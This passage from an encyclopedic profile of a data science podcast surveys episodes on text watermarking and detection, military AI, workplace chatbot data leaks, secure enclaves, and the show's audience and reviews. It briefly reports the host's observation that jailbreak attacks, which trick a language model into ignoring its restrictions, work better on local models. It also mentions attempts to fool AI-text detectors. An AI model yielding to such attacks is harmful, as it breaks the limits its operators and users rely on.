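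They spent seven minutes on watermarking, in which the company running a model hides a statistical signal in its output. In one common design, the model uses words from a secret list slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a detector that has the list counts them. Suppose listed words make up about 50% of ordinary text and 60% of watermarked text. A watermarked passage of 25 words would then contain about 15 listed words instead of 12.5, a difference that easily arises by chance. A passage of 400 words would contain about 240 instead of 200, which almost never happens by chance. This is one reason the length of a text, which they also discussed, matters so much.

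They also discussed attempts to fool detectors, and false positives, where a detector labels human writing as machine-written. Even a false positive rate of 1% would mean ten false accusations among a thousand honest students. The longest part of the conversation, ten minutes, was about the limits of the technology.

### Autonomous weapons

In episode 275, on 16 December 2024, Gadaleta spoke alone about military AI. He discussed autonomous vehicles, surveillance, prediction and software that helps commanders make decisions, and asked whether such systems could start the next global conflict. He spent less than three of the seventeen minutes on ethics and international regulation combined, though the episode notes advertise "chilling ethical questions".

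He returned to the subject in May 2025 with a series called Warcoded. Its first episode covered intelligence and surveillance, including software that identifies targets in drone footage. The second covered the steps of an attack, from spotting a threat to striking it. Gadaleta distinguished between weapons with a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, and weapons that operate without human involvement. AI's military appeal is that it shortens the time between seeing a target and acting, but this also gives the supervising human less time to notice a mistake.

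Amethix and Intrepid AI, which sells tools for building drones and other autonomous systems, sponsored the series. Gadaleta already listed defence among Amethix's fields in 2024, so he was covering a market where his own company sought work. The same companies sponsored a September 2025 episode with Jonas Singer, head of Vector Group. The episode dismissed most defence start-ups as software engineers "cosplaying as military innovators". That may be fair, but neither the host nor the sponsors were neutral.

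### Leaks through workplace AI

Episode 301, *Productivity is the new data breach*, is closest to Gadaleta's training in software security. He argued that companies guard against hackers while their own employees give the data away "one ChatGPT prompt at a time". An employee who wants a contract summarised or some code fixed pastes it into a chatbot, which sends it to another company's computers. Defences designed to stop intruders may not detect this, because nobody has broken in.

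He called the result the biggest corporate espionage of all time, which is an exaggeration. Espionage requires intent to steal, whereas the damage here depends on what the chatbot company stores, who can read it and whether it is used for training. His basic warning is still valid, because the employer loses control over the data whatever the chatbot company does with it.

One remedy is to run the model on the company's own machines. In Ep. 307 he recommended this for embeddings, the lists of numbers that AI systems use to compare texts by meaning, when a company needs full control over where its data is. He still considered outside services useful for complex reasoning, though they bring more exposure. In September 2023 he had also pointed out that attacks that trick a language model into ignoring its restrictions work even better on local models, because these models have had less correction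 from human feedback.

He had discussed another remedy in October 2022 with Daniel Huynh, head of the French company Mithril Security. Huynh's software ran models inside an enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects even from the operating system and the hypervisor, so the owner of the computer could run a model without seeing the data. Gadaleta called this approach "probably one of the most feasible and reliable" for private machine learning. It also requires trusting less of the machine than his doctoral work did, which relied on the hypervisor being secure.

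### Audience and reception

There is no independent count of listeners. In a pitch to advertisers, Gadaleta claimed more than 150,000 downloads after 33 episodes, or about 4,500 per episode. The pitch is undated, but the episode count suggests spring 2018. He described the audience as 70% male, aged 18 to 42, and mainly in the United States, Canada and central Europe. The show also advertises itself as one of the ten best data science podcasts without naming who ranked it.

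The podcast has had modest, fluctuating popularity on Apple's charts. It ranked 66th among British technology podcasts on 11 March 2025 and 100th two days later. In June 2026 it ranked 144th in the technology chart in Israel, 178th in Canada and 228th in Saudi Arabia.

The podcast has received some outside recognition. In August 2021 Kathleen Walch and Ron Schmelzer interviewed Gadaleta for the AI Today podcast episode *Interview with Francesco Gadaleta, host of Data Science at Home podcast*. They discussed trends in AI and how organisations manage their data, and Gadaleta republished the conversation as his own Ep. 168. Coursera's *17 Data Science Podcasts to Listen to in 2025* also includes the show and recommends an episode on machine intelligence and the human brain. Both suggest that people in the field knew the podcast, but neither assesses its accuracy.

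Listeners had given the podcast an average of 4.3 out of 5 across 183 ratings by June 2026. That is few for a show with over 300 episodes, and people who rate a podcast tend to feel strongly about it. In its summary of the reviews, Rephonic praises Gadaleta's "crystal-clear explanations", though some listeners wanted more technical depth. One reviewer liked that he and Ferrante had asked whether AI was worth the investment, when most technology podcasts assume it is.

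In a one-star review from about 2024, titled "Baseless cynicism", a reviewer complained of "contrarian takes for the sake of being different". The reviewer had looked for arguments against the hype and found none. The criticism fits the mockery of Altman better than the episode on compression, where Gadaleta used a theorem to test the hype.
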